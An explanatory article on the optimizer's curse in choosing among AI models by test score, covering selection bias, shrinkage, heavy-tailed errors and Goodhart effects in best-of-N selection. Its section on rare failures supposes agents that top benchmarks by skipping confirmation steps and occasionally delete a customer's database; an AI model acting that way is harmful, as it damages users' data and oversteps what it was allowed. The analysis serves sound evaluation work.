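# The optimizer's curse in choosing the best of many AI models by observed performance

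## Why the top scorer tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. It comes from choosing, and it appears wherever people rate several options imperfectly and take the one that looks best, such as when they choose among oil leases, investment projects, or early-stage medical research. AI developers face it constantly because they rarely build only one system.

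A developer may have several versions of an AI system to compare. These may be checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, or fine-tunes, which are existing models trained further on narrower material. They may also be different prompts (the standing instructions a model works under) or different agents, which are models connected to software so that they can act in steps, for instance by running code. Each version is a *candidate*. The developer gives all K candidates the same n tasks, called the *selection test*, and keeps the top scorer.

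### A test score is an estimate

Suppose a candidate solves 350 of 500 tasks. Its score on those tasks is exactly 70%, but the developer usually wants to know its *true score*, the average it would get over unlimited tasks of the same kind. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Among the 22 language models in NIST's data, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

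If a candidate's true score is p and the test is a random sample of n tasks, its observed score has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.7 and n = 500, this is about two percentage points, so a candidate with a true score of 70% will score below 68% or above 72% on roughly one such test in three.

An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors average to zero over many repetitions. Let μᵢ be the true score of candidate i and Vᵢ its observed score. The observed score is unbiased if E[Vᵢ | μ] = μᵢ, meaning that with the true scores held fixed, the average of Vᵢ over many fresh tests equals μᵢ. A fairly run test on randomly sampled tasks gives an unbiased score for each candidate separately, but bias arises when the developer uses the scores to pick one.

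### How picking the maximum creates the bias

Suppose two candidates have the same true score, and each observed score is equally likely to be two points too high or two points too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and in those cases the developer picks a candidate whose score is too high. The winner's score is therefore two points too high 75% of the time and two points too low 25% of the time. The *overestimate*, which is the winner's score on the selection test minus its true score, averages one point, even though neither candidate's score is biased.

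The two-candidate case is a version of an example in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), the paper that named the effect. The paper also covers errors that move together. If the errors in both scores always match, picking the higher score does not favour the luckier candidate, and the overestimate vanishes. AI candidates that take the same test fall between this case and fully independent errors. An easy batch of tasks raises all their scores without favouring any candidate, so the overestimate comes from the luck that differs between them.

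The best-known example in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by 85% of the noise's standard deviation. If three equally good models take a test where that standard deviation is two points, the top score will be 1.7 points too high on average. The gap grows with the number of candidates.

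The result does not depend on bell curves or on equal options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line. Let w be the candidate with the highest observed score and b the candidate with the highest true score. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left-hand inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true score than b, and the right-hand one holds because no candidate has a higher observed score than w. Over many tests, b's errors average to zero because the choice of b doesn't depend on the observed scores. The overestimate on the left therefore averages at least zero, and it averages more than zero unless the top observed score always belongs to a candidate with the highest true score.

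The winning score can be biased even when every score is unbiased, because unbiasedness describes how scores average out over repeated tests with the true scores held fixed. A developer choosing a model has only one set of scores and does not know the true ones. Smith and Winkler make this point in a passage quoted by a commenter on lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*: at the moment of choice "we know V but we do not know mu", where V is the observed scores and mu the true ones. A very high score is evidence of both ability and luck, and the highest of many probably reflects some of each. Their remedy is to work out the average true value given the scores, which in practice means *shrinkage*, moving each observed score towards the group average in proportion to how unreliable it is.

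### Good choices with inflated scores

The overestimate is largest when the three options are identical, so Smith and Winkler also tested true values spaced evenly apart, at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same noise. The disappointment shrinks as the gap Δ widens, to 0.54 at a gap of one. Their paper originally reported a faster decline, to 0.22, but a reader, Tim Nieman, spotted an error in the simulation, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gave the new figure. The error did not affect the reported 73% chance of picking the best option.

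The figures printed in the 2006 paper match the middle term of the proof above, which is the winning estimate minus the true value of the *best* option. The disappointment is the winning estimate minus the true value of the *chosen* option, so it is larger by the value lost from sometimes choosing a lesser option.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment (corrected) | Winning estimate minus best option's true value (printed in 2006) | Value lost by choosing a lesser option | Best option chosen |
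| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 33% (all equal) |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 92% |

At a gap of one, the winning estimate averages 1.22 and the option behind it is worth 0.68 on average, so a chooser who believed the estimate would expect 0.54 too much. Taking the top scorer is still a good policy, because an option picked at random would be worth zero on average. The winning estimate is too high on average even when the best option wins, since luck helped it to win. Integrating over the same three bell curves gives an average excess of about 0.34 in that case, and about 1.1 when one of the other two options wins.

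A winning model can be a good choice even if its score was inflated, so finding the inflation doesn't prove that the developer should have kept a different candidate. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, where he says that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and that the decisions may be perfectly good.

The table also shows that the problem is larger when the scores are less reliable. In statistics, the *reliability* of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. It is zero when all candidates are equally good and close to one when their true scores differ by much more than the noise. Late in a project, when every remaining candidate is a slight variation on the same good system, reliability is likely to be low even on a careful test.

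Some scores are often noisier than others, and picking the highest is then a poor policy as well as a source of inflated numbers. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, describes ten plans with precise estimates and ten with rough ones. Picking the maximum favours the rough ones because they produce more extreme values. A commenter on lukeprog's post gave an example with boxes of coins. One box was labelled 50, with almost no error. Nine others had labels that could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction, and the highest of these read 60. All nine held 45 coins, so whoever took the box marked 60 would overestimate its contents by 15 and get about five fewer coins than were in the box labelled 50. An AI developer can make the same mistake when comparing an agent that ran on 50 tasks with one that ran on 500. Shrinkage would pull the noisier score down further and could reverse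 the order. If all the scores are equally noisy, it pulls them all in by the same proportion and doesn't change the ranking.

### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came from the oil business. Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who worked for Atlantic Richfield (Arco), introduced the *winner's curse* in a 1971 article on competitive bidding. Arco had once won everything it bid on at a lease sale and strained its budget for a couple of years, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*. Each oil company bidding for a tract relies on its own experts' estimate of what lies under it. The company with the most optimistic experts tends to win, so a company's estimates for the tracts it wins prove too high even if its estimates are right on average. The engineers thought this explained why drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had, since 1950, paid "something less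 than the local credit union", as quoted in Thaler (1988), *The Winner's Curse*. In *On Competitive Bidding*, Oren and Williams (1975) then built a model that supported the hypothesis and showed that it held much more generally.

Field data on the leases were open to dispute. Thaler reports one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, and another that found profits under different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices. A classroom experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson gave clearer evidence. They auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. Selecting the highest bid was enough to make winners overpay on average, even though the group had underestimated the jars' value.

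In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March extended the idea from auctions to decisions in general. Their article described what they called postdecision surprise, the difference between what an option delivers and what the decision maker expected of it. Smith and Winkler used the term in 2006 when they showed that the average surprise is negative for anyone who consistently picks the highest estimate. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently reached much the same result in a rarely cited 2007 paper.

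The winner's curse in auctions arises from the same statistical effect, but it differs in ways that matter for AI. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one item, whereas a developer uses one test to estimate the quality of many models. Kagel and Levin (2001) point out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that when the item is worth the same to every bidder, as in the pure form of the auction, it makes no difference to efficiency who gets it. A developer, however, can pick the wrong model. A bidder also has to outguess rivals while seeing only its own estimate, but a developer sees all K scores and can use their spread to judge how much of the winner's lead is luck. A bidder who overestimates the item overpays immediately, while a developer's overestimate does harm only later, if at all, when somebody relies on the score.

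The term "winner's curse" has several meanings. Kagel and Levin complain that economists use it both for the losses of bidders who ignore the effect and for the adjustment that sensible bidders make to avoid those losses. In statistics it now covers any overestimate caused by selection, and recent AI papers mostly use it in that sense. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, applies it to benchmark results, where the option that did best has probably benefited from favourable noise.

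### Three separate questions

A developer may want to know whether the winner of a selection test has too high a score, was the wrong candidate to keep, or is more dangerous than the others. These are different questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

A *held-out test*, which uses tasks that played no part in choosing the candidate, directly checks whether the winning score is too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote its own instructions and chose among the versions using 16 test items. The reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two datasets, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

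Whether the developer kept the wrong candidate depends on the alternatives, and correcting the winner's score may do little to answer that question. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on a test of 500 tasks. A statistical correction reduced the inflation of the winning score, but the two models remained hard to rank. Choosing the wrong one would lower the true success rate by only half a percentage point, which few developers would notice. In Smith and Winkler's example, the average loss from wrong choices is greatest when the gaps between candidates are moderate, because mistakes are still fairly common and each one causes a noticeable loss.

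The failures that worry people most may never occur during the test. An agent might finish more coding tasks than its rivals because it skips confirmation steps, but also delete a customer's database once in a hundred thousand runs. A test of 500 tasks would almost certainly not reveal this flaw. Even if the agent's score were accurate to a fraction of a point and its true score were the highest of all the candidates, it would still be the one to avoid. In this case, skipping confirmation steps both raises the score and causes the deletions. If the flaw were unrelated to the score, the top scorer would be about as likely as any other candidate to have it.

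Averages are also a poor guide here because losses from rare failures may have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. One failure can then outweigh thousands of ordinary successes. The *tail index* measures how heavy the tail is, and extremes matter more when the index is lower. Errors in the scores themselves can also have heavy tails, in which case most of the top score's lead may come from a single extreme error.

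## Theory: how the overestimate grows with the number of candidates

If all K candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate is σ × e_K, where σ is the standard deviation of one candidate's error and e_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, e₃ = 0.85.

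| K | Expected maximum e_K | √(2 ln K) | With correction terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 |

The approximation √(2 ln K) is the distance above the mean, in standard deviations, that a single draw has roughly a one-in-K chance of exceeding. The tail of a bell curve falls approximately as e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/K gives x = √(2 ln K). The real tail is thinner by a factor of about x√(2π), so the formula overestimates the average maximum, by 62% at K = 4 and by 15% at K = 1,000. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses the standard correction, which subtracts (ln ln K + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln K)). This gives the most likely value of the maximum,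 and adding 0.577/√(2 ln K) gives its average, as in the last column.

The expected maximum grows slowly. It is 1.54 for ten candidates, the next 90 add 0.97, and the next 900 add only 0.73.

If 100 candidates that all have a true score of 80% take a selection test of 500 pass/fail tasks, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The overestimate is therefore about 1.8 × 2.5 = 4.5 points, so the top scorer would average 84.5% even though it is no better than the others.

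### Candidates that really differ

Usually some candidates are better than others. Suppose the true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ around the group average. The observed scores have standard deviation s = √(τ² + σ²), so the winner's observed score lies s × e_K above the average. Their reliability is R = τ²/s². Among candidates with a given observed lead over the average, the true lead is on average R times as large. The winner's true lead is therefore R × s × e_K, and the rest of its apparent lead is the overestimate:

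overestimate = (1 − R) × s × e_K.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives this result and identifies the expression for the true lead as the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

In the example with 500 tasks, if the true scores vary around 80% with a standard deviation of one point, s is 2.05 points and R is 0.24. The winner of 100 candidates appears to be 5.1 points above average, but its true score is only about 1.2 points above, so the overestimate is 3.9 points. The highest true score among the candidates is about 2.5 points above average, so the developer gets roughly half of the available gain. In this model, that share is always the square root of the reliability, R.

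Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 would add about 1.5 points to the winner's observed lead, but only about 0.4 points of that would be a true improvement. The other 1.1 points would be overestimate due to luck.

The formula is less accurate when the true scores don't follow a bell curve. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* found that a few catastrophic rewrites of an instruction can stretch the lower end of the distribution, and that the bell-curve version then overstates reliability. These rewrites increase the variance of the true scores but don't help a developer tell the good candidates apart.

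Many developers adopt a change only if it beats the current version, and this rule creates an overestimate even when K = 1. The same paper gives an example in which a change makes a system worse by an amount e, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The developer adopts the change only when the error exceeds e. The error then averages 1.53e, so the harmful change looks, on average, like an improvement of about half of e.

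### More tasks, real gaps and shared errors

The noise σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the test from 500 to 2,000 tasks halves the overestimate for equal candidates, from 4.5 points to about 2.2. If the true scores vary by one point, the overestimate falls by more than half, from 3.9 points to 1.5, and the winner's true lead rises from 1.2 points to 1.9 because the larger test ranks the candidates better. With 100 equal candidates instead of 10, the test needs about 2.7 times as many tasks to keep the overestimate the same.

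Real differences in quality between candidates also reduce the overestimate. The winner's error can't be greater than the largest error in the group, and it equals the largest error every time only if the candidates are equally good. If the true scores varied by three points instead of one, the overestimate in the example would be 2.3 points. Candidates that are too weak to win hardly affect the overestimate, so a developer who tests 50 serious contenders and 50 hopeless ones should use K = 50 in the formula.

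Candidates usually face the same tasks, so they share some of their error, which can make the overestimate much smaller. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of r, each error splits into a part common to all candidates, with variance rσ², and a part specific to one candidate, with variance (1 − r)σ². Only the specific part inflates the winner's score, so the overestimate for equal candidates is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.7 cuts the 4.5 points to about 2.5.

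A developer can estimate this correlation from how often two candidates get different results on the same task. Two candidates that each solve 80% of tasks will differ on 32% of them if their results are uncorrelated, but on only about 10% at a correlation of 0.7. Shared errors also help the developer choose a better candidate. If true scores vary by one point, a correlation of 0.7 raises the winner's true lead from 1.2 points to 1.8 and lowers the overestimate from 3.9 points to 1.7.

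### Checkpoints from a single training run

Successive checkpoints are a special case. Neighbours are nearly the same model, but checkpoints saved far apart may differ a good deal, so one correlation cannot describe every pair. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) gives a result that allows any pattern of correlations. Each candidate's walk runs over test tasks, not training time. Its value after each task is the number of points the candidate has scored so far minus the number expected from its true score.

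The paper defines the *selection premium* as the expected gain from seeing one more task before picking the leader, compared with picking it now. In symbols, if u_k is candidate k's position and Y_k is its next step,

φ(u) = E[max(u_k + Y_k)] − max u_k.

The sum of the average premiums over all n tasks equals the expected height of the highest walk. For equally good candidates, that height is the winner's expected overestimate in points scored. The premium is never negative. It is largest when all the walks are level and zero once the leader is so far ahead that the next task cannot change the order. The identity still holds if the developer uses the results so far to decide when to stop testing.

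If the steps are normally distributed, the average premium at the i-th task is proportional to √i − √(i−1), for any number of candidates and any correlations between them. By the 26th task, this average is below 10% of its initial value. The total premium over n tasks keeps growing, but only in proportion to √n. In the example with 100 equal candidates and independent errors, the winner has about 11 more correct answers than expected from its true accuracy after 125 tasks, and about 22 more after 500. The overestimate of its accuracy therefore falls from 9 percentage points to 4.5.

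The overestimate depends on how strongly the checkpoints' errors are correlated. Suppose that 100 equally good checkpoints take the 500-task test, and that the correlation between their errors declines steadily with the distance between them in the run, from nearly one for neighbours to 0.7 for the first and last. The overestimate is then about one point, compared with 2.5 points if every pair had a correlation of 0.7. Saving checkpoints more often from the same run would not raise it above about 1.1 points, because each extra checkpoint is almost a copy of its neighbours. A hundred fine-tunes trained separately on different data are likely to be less alike, so the best score among them would be more inflated.

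### Errors with a heavy upper tail

The analysis so far assumes that the errors have thin tails, so very large errors are too rare to matter. A faulty grader can break that assumption, for instance by awarding a perfect score to any program that crashes it in a certain way. The true score then has to mean the score a correct grader would award, because a fresh test marked by the faulty grader would repeat the mistake.

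The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of an error larger than x is (x_min/x)^α, where α is the tail index. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) uses this distribution to model researchers who try many tweaks and keep the one that most improves their results. The median of the largest of K draws is about x_min × (K/ln 2)^(1/α), so it grows as K^(1/α). With a tail index of 3, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 makes the largest error 4.6 times as big, while under a bell curve it roughly doubles.

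Heavy tails also change the most likely explanation of a very high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, one extreme value is probably responsible. A candidate that scores far above the others is probably both good and lucky if errors are thin-tailed, but if errors are heavy-tailed, it may be an average candidate with one very large error in its favour.

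### When more selection stops helping

The chosen model can be a good choice even though its score is inflated, and under a bell curve the choice keeps improving as K grows. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this case *regressional Goodhart*, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the measure equals the true goal plus bell-curve noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. They regard this effect as unavoidable, but a higher measure in the model still means a higher expected value of the goal.

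*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) concluded from the same model that true value always rises with measured value if true value follows a bell curve and the independent noise either does too or stays within narrow limits. In the paper's experiments, true value fell after a point, so either the noise was of a different kind or a different kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

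Two years later, Kwa and colleagues proved what happens to the average true value of options scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises, when error and true value are independent. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, this average falls back to the average of all options, so extreme selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

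*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) states the condition most clearly. It studies *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes many answers to one prompt and a second model, the *reward model*, scores them. The system returns the highest-scoring answer. The answers are the candidates, so the paper's N is K here. In its analysis, true value has a maximum and the error is independent of true value.

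Suppose a candidate scores 20 points above average. It might be 5 points better than average with an error of 15, or exactly average with an error of 20. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer an error of 20 is than an error of 15. If errors follow a bell curve, an extra 5 points of error reduces the probability by a larger factor the more extreme the score, so the highest scores point to the best candidates. If the errors have an exponential tail, the extra 5 points reduces the probability by the same factor at every score, and the winner's true value levels off between the average and the maximum as the number of candidates, K, grows. If they have a power-law tail, an error of 1,005 is hardly rarer than one of 1,000, so an extreme score carries almost no information about the candidate. The winner's expected true value then rises at first, peaks at some finite K and returns to the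 average.

Gui and colleagues also prove that more selection can never hurt, whatever the distribution of true values, if the logarithm of the error's probability density is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Bell curves and exponential tails meet this condition, but power laws don't. For any error that doesn't meet it, there are some distributions of true values under which a higher score sometimes indicates a worse candidate.

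The return to the average can be slow. It occurs at a rate of K^(−1/α), where α is the tail index of the errors. At K = 512, this factor is about 0.08 for a tail index of 2.5 and 0.81 for a tail index of 30. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, errors with a tail index of 6 or less produced a clear downturn, while those with an index of 30 produced none. A developer can't rule out a later downturn by looking at small values of K, because a defect confined to the top 0.1% of candidates has little effect until K approaches 1,000.

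Strict selection can fail even when score and true value are highly correlated overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a score that added an error with a tail index of 2.5. The error's standard deviation was only 1/256 of the true value's, which implies a correlation of about 0.99999. As selection became stricter, the expected true value of the selected candidates rose, then dropped sharply and ended where it would have been without any selection. When the true value itself had a power-law tail with an index of 6, harm appeared only when selection reached about one in four million. If the true value has a heavier tail than the error, the score remains an excellent measure under extreme selection.

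The independence of errors from true values is a strong assumption. Without it, picking the highest score can fail to find a better-than-average candidate, even when the errors follow a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard bell curve, and scores are noisy for candidates within one standard deviation of the average but exact for all others. Every score is unbiased, yet as the number of candidates grows, the highest scores eventually all belong to the noisy middle group, and the winner's expected true value returns to the average. Gui and colleagues show that selection can do worse than a random pick if the noise is greatest for the worst candidates.

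Yano and colleagues calculate when this reversal occurs for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose correct answers score higher by D on average, but the standard deviation of incorrect answers' scores is larger by d. As the number of answers K grows, the larger spread offsets more of the lead, and the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly K = e^(D²/2d²). That is about 90 answers if D is three times d, and about 3,000 if D is four times d.

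Measurements on reward models suggest that such failures are uncommon and concentrated. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall. All six involved the same programming benchmark. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Another became less accurate from the second answer onwards and lost 17.1 points. These figures concern choices among answers, so they can't be used to estimate how often selection among whole models goes wrong.

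A developer may not be able to detect the problem from the scores alone. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose in *Best-of-Tails* to estimate the shape of the upper tail for each prompt and select less aggressively when it is heavy, and they report better results than with fixed rules. However, their scores lie between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail there means that many answers score near the maximum. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores predicted failures no better than chance. Merit and error can produce the same pattern of high scores, and a developer needs some answers whose correctness is already known to tell them apart.

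### Why averages of bounded scores rarely behave this way

Most AI benchmarks average many task scores, each between 0 and 1. In a 500-task test, a bug that wrongly passes one task raises the average by 0.2 percentage points, so a large overestimate would need dozens of errors in the model's favor. If tasks are independent, the average therefore has a thin-tailed error even when the grader occasionally makes large mistakes.

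The average overestimate also has an upper limit that holds for any correlations between candidates and any gaps between their true scores. De la Pena and colleagues bound the expected maximum of errors whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. Applied to each candidate's errors, their argument limits the average overestimate to √(ln K/(2n)) for K candidates and n tasks scored between 0 and 1. With 500 tasks, this is 6.8 points for 100 candidates and 11.8 points for a million.

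This protection disappears when one fault affects a candidate's whole run. Suppose one candidate in 200 triggers a bug that awards it 100%, and that triggering the bug is unrelated to quality. Everything else is as in the earlier example, with 500 tasks and true scores that vary by one point around 80%.

| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Average overestimate (points) | Winner's true lead over the average (points) |
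| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 18% | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 39% | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 19.9 | 0.0 |

The true lead peaks at about 40 candidates and then disappears, just as it does with a power-law error. The overestimate cannot keep growing as K^(1/α), because no score can exceed 100%. A perfect score might make a developer suspicious, but a bug that added 15 points would do almost as much damage and be less noticeable. Testing on more tasks would not help, because the bug affects all of them.

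A test that misrepresents the conditions of use can have a similar effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommender system and scored them with a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape what users say they want. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version it ranked highest scored 986 on that goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

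Scores without an upper limit need more care because they can have heavy tails. For example, an agent that trades shares may be scored in dollars, and Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns have heavy tails. A single lucky trade could then decide which of many agents scores highest. Capping the result of each trade would make the tail light, but the score would no longer reflect the size of the largest gains and losses.

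## Theory: rare failures that the test never sampled

A test can count a loss only if the loss happens while the test is running. Suppose a candidate fails badly on a fraction p of tasks, and the n tasks in the selection test are a random sample of those it will face in use. It gets through each task without such a failure with probability 1 − p. Its chance of a *clean record*, meaning no failure of that kind on any of the n tasks, is therefore

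(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

A candidate that fails on average once in 100 tasks has a 0.7% chance of completing a 500-task test with no failures. The chance rises to 61% for one failure in 1,000 tasks and 99.5% for one in 100,000. The expected number of failures in a test is pn, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of tasks. When pn is well below one, the test will usually miss the problem.

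A failure that the test misses can still happen often in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found queries that produced harmful answers only after 10,000 or more attempts. A system that fails once in a million tasks would have a 99.95% chance of passing a 500-task test, but it would fail about once a day if it handled a million tasks a day.

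### Safe and risky candidates

Suppose a developer ranks candidates by their average earnings per task. Safe candidates earn 1.00 on every task. Risky ones earn 1.02, but once in 1,000 tasks they also lose 100. These losses average 0.10 per task, so a risky candidate's true score is 0.92.

In a 500-task test, a risky candidate has a 61% chance of having no failures. It then scores 1.02, higher than every safe candidate. One failure lowers its score by 100/500 = 0.20 to 0.82, below every safe candidate. No single test of this length can give a score near its true value of 0.92.

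If the pool contains one risky candidate, the top scorer is risky 61% of the time. If it contains five, the top scorer is risky 99% of the time, because it is safe only when all five fail during the test, which has a probability of about 1% (0.39⁵). The winner's true score averages 0.95 with one risky candidate and 0.92 with five. A candidate drawn at random from a pool of 100, five of them risky, would average 0.996. Choosing the top scorer is therefore worse than choosing at random, even though nothing is wrong with the grading and each candidate's score is unbiased.

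Testing more candidates makes this worse. If exactly one candidate in a hundred is risky, a developer who tests 500 instead of 100 has five risky candidates instead of one. Taking the runner-up instead of the winner would hardly help, because with five risky candidates the runner-up is also risky 92% of the time. A longer test would help. Cutting the chance of a risky winner to 5% takes about 3,000 tasks with one risky candidate and about 4,600 with five.

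The 99% figure assumes that the five candidates fail independently. If they are closely related and fail on exactly the same tasks, the test catches all of them or none, and the top scorer is risky 61% of the time, the same as with a single risky candidate.

The example also leaves out ordinary noise. Suppose earnings vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a 500-task average a standard deviation of about 0.009. Some of the safe candidates will then score above 1.02 by luck. With one risky candidate among 100, the chance that it wins falls from 61% to about 25%, which is still 25 times the 1% chance of picking it at random.

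### An underestimated risk need not mean a riskier winner

Selection sometimes favours dangerous candidates, as this example suggests, but that statement combines three separate claims that hold under different conditions.

The most general claim is that the test underestimates the winner's failure rate on average, even if all the candidates are identical. Suppose every candidate is of the risky type, which fails on one task in 1,000. For a candidate chosen in advance, the test records no loss 61% of the time and too large a loss the rest of the time, and the average is the correct 0.10 per task. With two candidates, the developer keeps the one with fewer failures, and the average recorded loss drops to 0.033. With five it drops to 0.002, because the winner almost always has no recorded failures, even though its true failure rate is the same as the others'.

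The winner is riskier than the average candidate only if risk raises the ordinary score, meaning the score a candidate gets when nothing goes badly wrong. In the example, risk adds 0.02 to that score, and risky candidates make up 5% of the pool of 100 but 99% of the winners.

If risk has no effect on the ordinary score, the opposite is true, and selection helps because a clean record is evidence of safety. Suppose 50 safe and 50 risky candidates all earn 1.00 on ordinary tasks. After the test, the 50 safe candidates and about 30 of the risky ones have clean records. The winner comes from this group of 80, so it is risky 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. Its average failure rate is 0.038%, while the pool's is 0.05%. The test still underestimates the winner's risk, since the winner's record shows no failures. If risky candidates also do worse on ordinary tasks, selection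 helps even more.

Selection starts to do harm when a risky candidate's advantage on ordinary tasks is large enough to offset the clean-record requirement. That requirement multiplies the candidate's chance of winning by (1 − p)^n, or 0.61 here, so the advantage has to raise that chance by a factor of at least 1.65. With one risky candidate among 100 and the same noise as before, an advantage of about 0.002 per task is enough. That is a tenth of the advantage in the example, and too small for a 500-task test to detect reliably.

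For rarer failures, a much smaller advantage is enough to cancel the test's protection. A risky candidate that fails once in 100,000 tasks has a clean record 99.5% of the time, so the test offers almost no protection, and an advantage of about 0.00002 per task cancels it. A developer therefore can't assume that selection is harmless just because risk and score look unrelated in the data. It is more useful to ask whether the candidate could have gained its lead by doing something dangerous, such as skipping a check.

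Risk can also help a candidate win by making a very high ordinary score more likely, even if the average stays the same. *A normative theory of luck* (2023), a paper on when success misleads, describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, the winner tends to be the firm with the most variable performance, whatever its average. Similarly, suppose a developer tests one risky candidate against 99 safe ones, and all have an average ordinary score of 1.00. If the risky candidate's score varies 1.5 times as much from test to test, it wins about 3.3% of the time, roughly three times its 1% share of the pool.

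### Extreme scores as a sign of unreliability

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu extended March's idea in a 2012 paper. In their model, as *A normative theory of luck* explains it, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when a popular song becomes more popular because people have heard of it. The strength of this feedback varies more between competitors than merit does, so the very top performers are mostly those with the strongest feedback and a lucky start, and the performers just below them have the highest expected merit. Denrell describes the broader finding of this line of work as being that high and sustained performance may indicate risky and inefficient practices.

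Liu tested the idea on 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. After a Top 20 hit, an act's next single was predicted to reach no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. The acts with the best predicted rank for their next single had charted between 22 and 30. Ordinary regression to the average doesn't fully explain this, because it would have pulled the top acts down but left them ahead of the rest.

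The safe-and-risky example has a similar structure. A candidate's chance of scoring 1.02 depends more on whether it takes the gamble than on its true merit, so a score of 1.02 identifies the gamblers. The better candidates are in the second tier, at 1.00. To choose one of them, the developer would have to reject every candidate in the top tier, and in practice noise would blur the boundary between the tiers. One important difference is that the top performers in Denrell and Liu's model have had exceptionally good luck, while a risky candidate in the example needs only to avoid an event that usually doesn't happen in 500 tasks.

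Espinosa and Ray (2022), in *Too Good To Be True?*, analyse people who can change the amount of noise in their own results, perhaps at some loss to themselves, in order to keep their position. The person judging them does best to distrust extreme results in both directions and keep only those people whose results fall in a middle range. Their analysis applies more directly to AI when competing teams submit the candidates, because a team can choose to gamble. Candidates call for less suspicion if nobody was aiming for the top of a ranking when training them.

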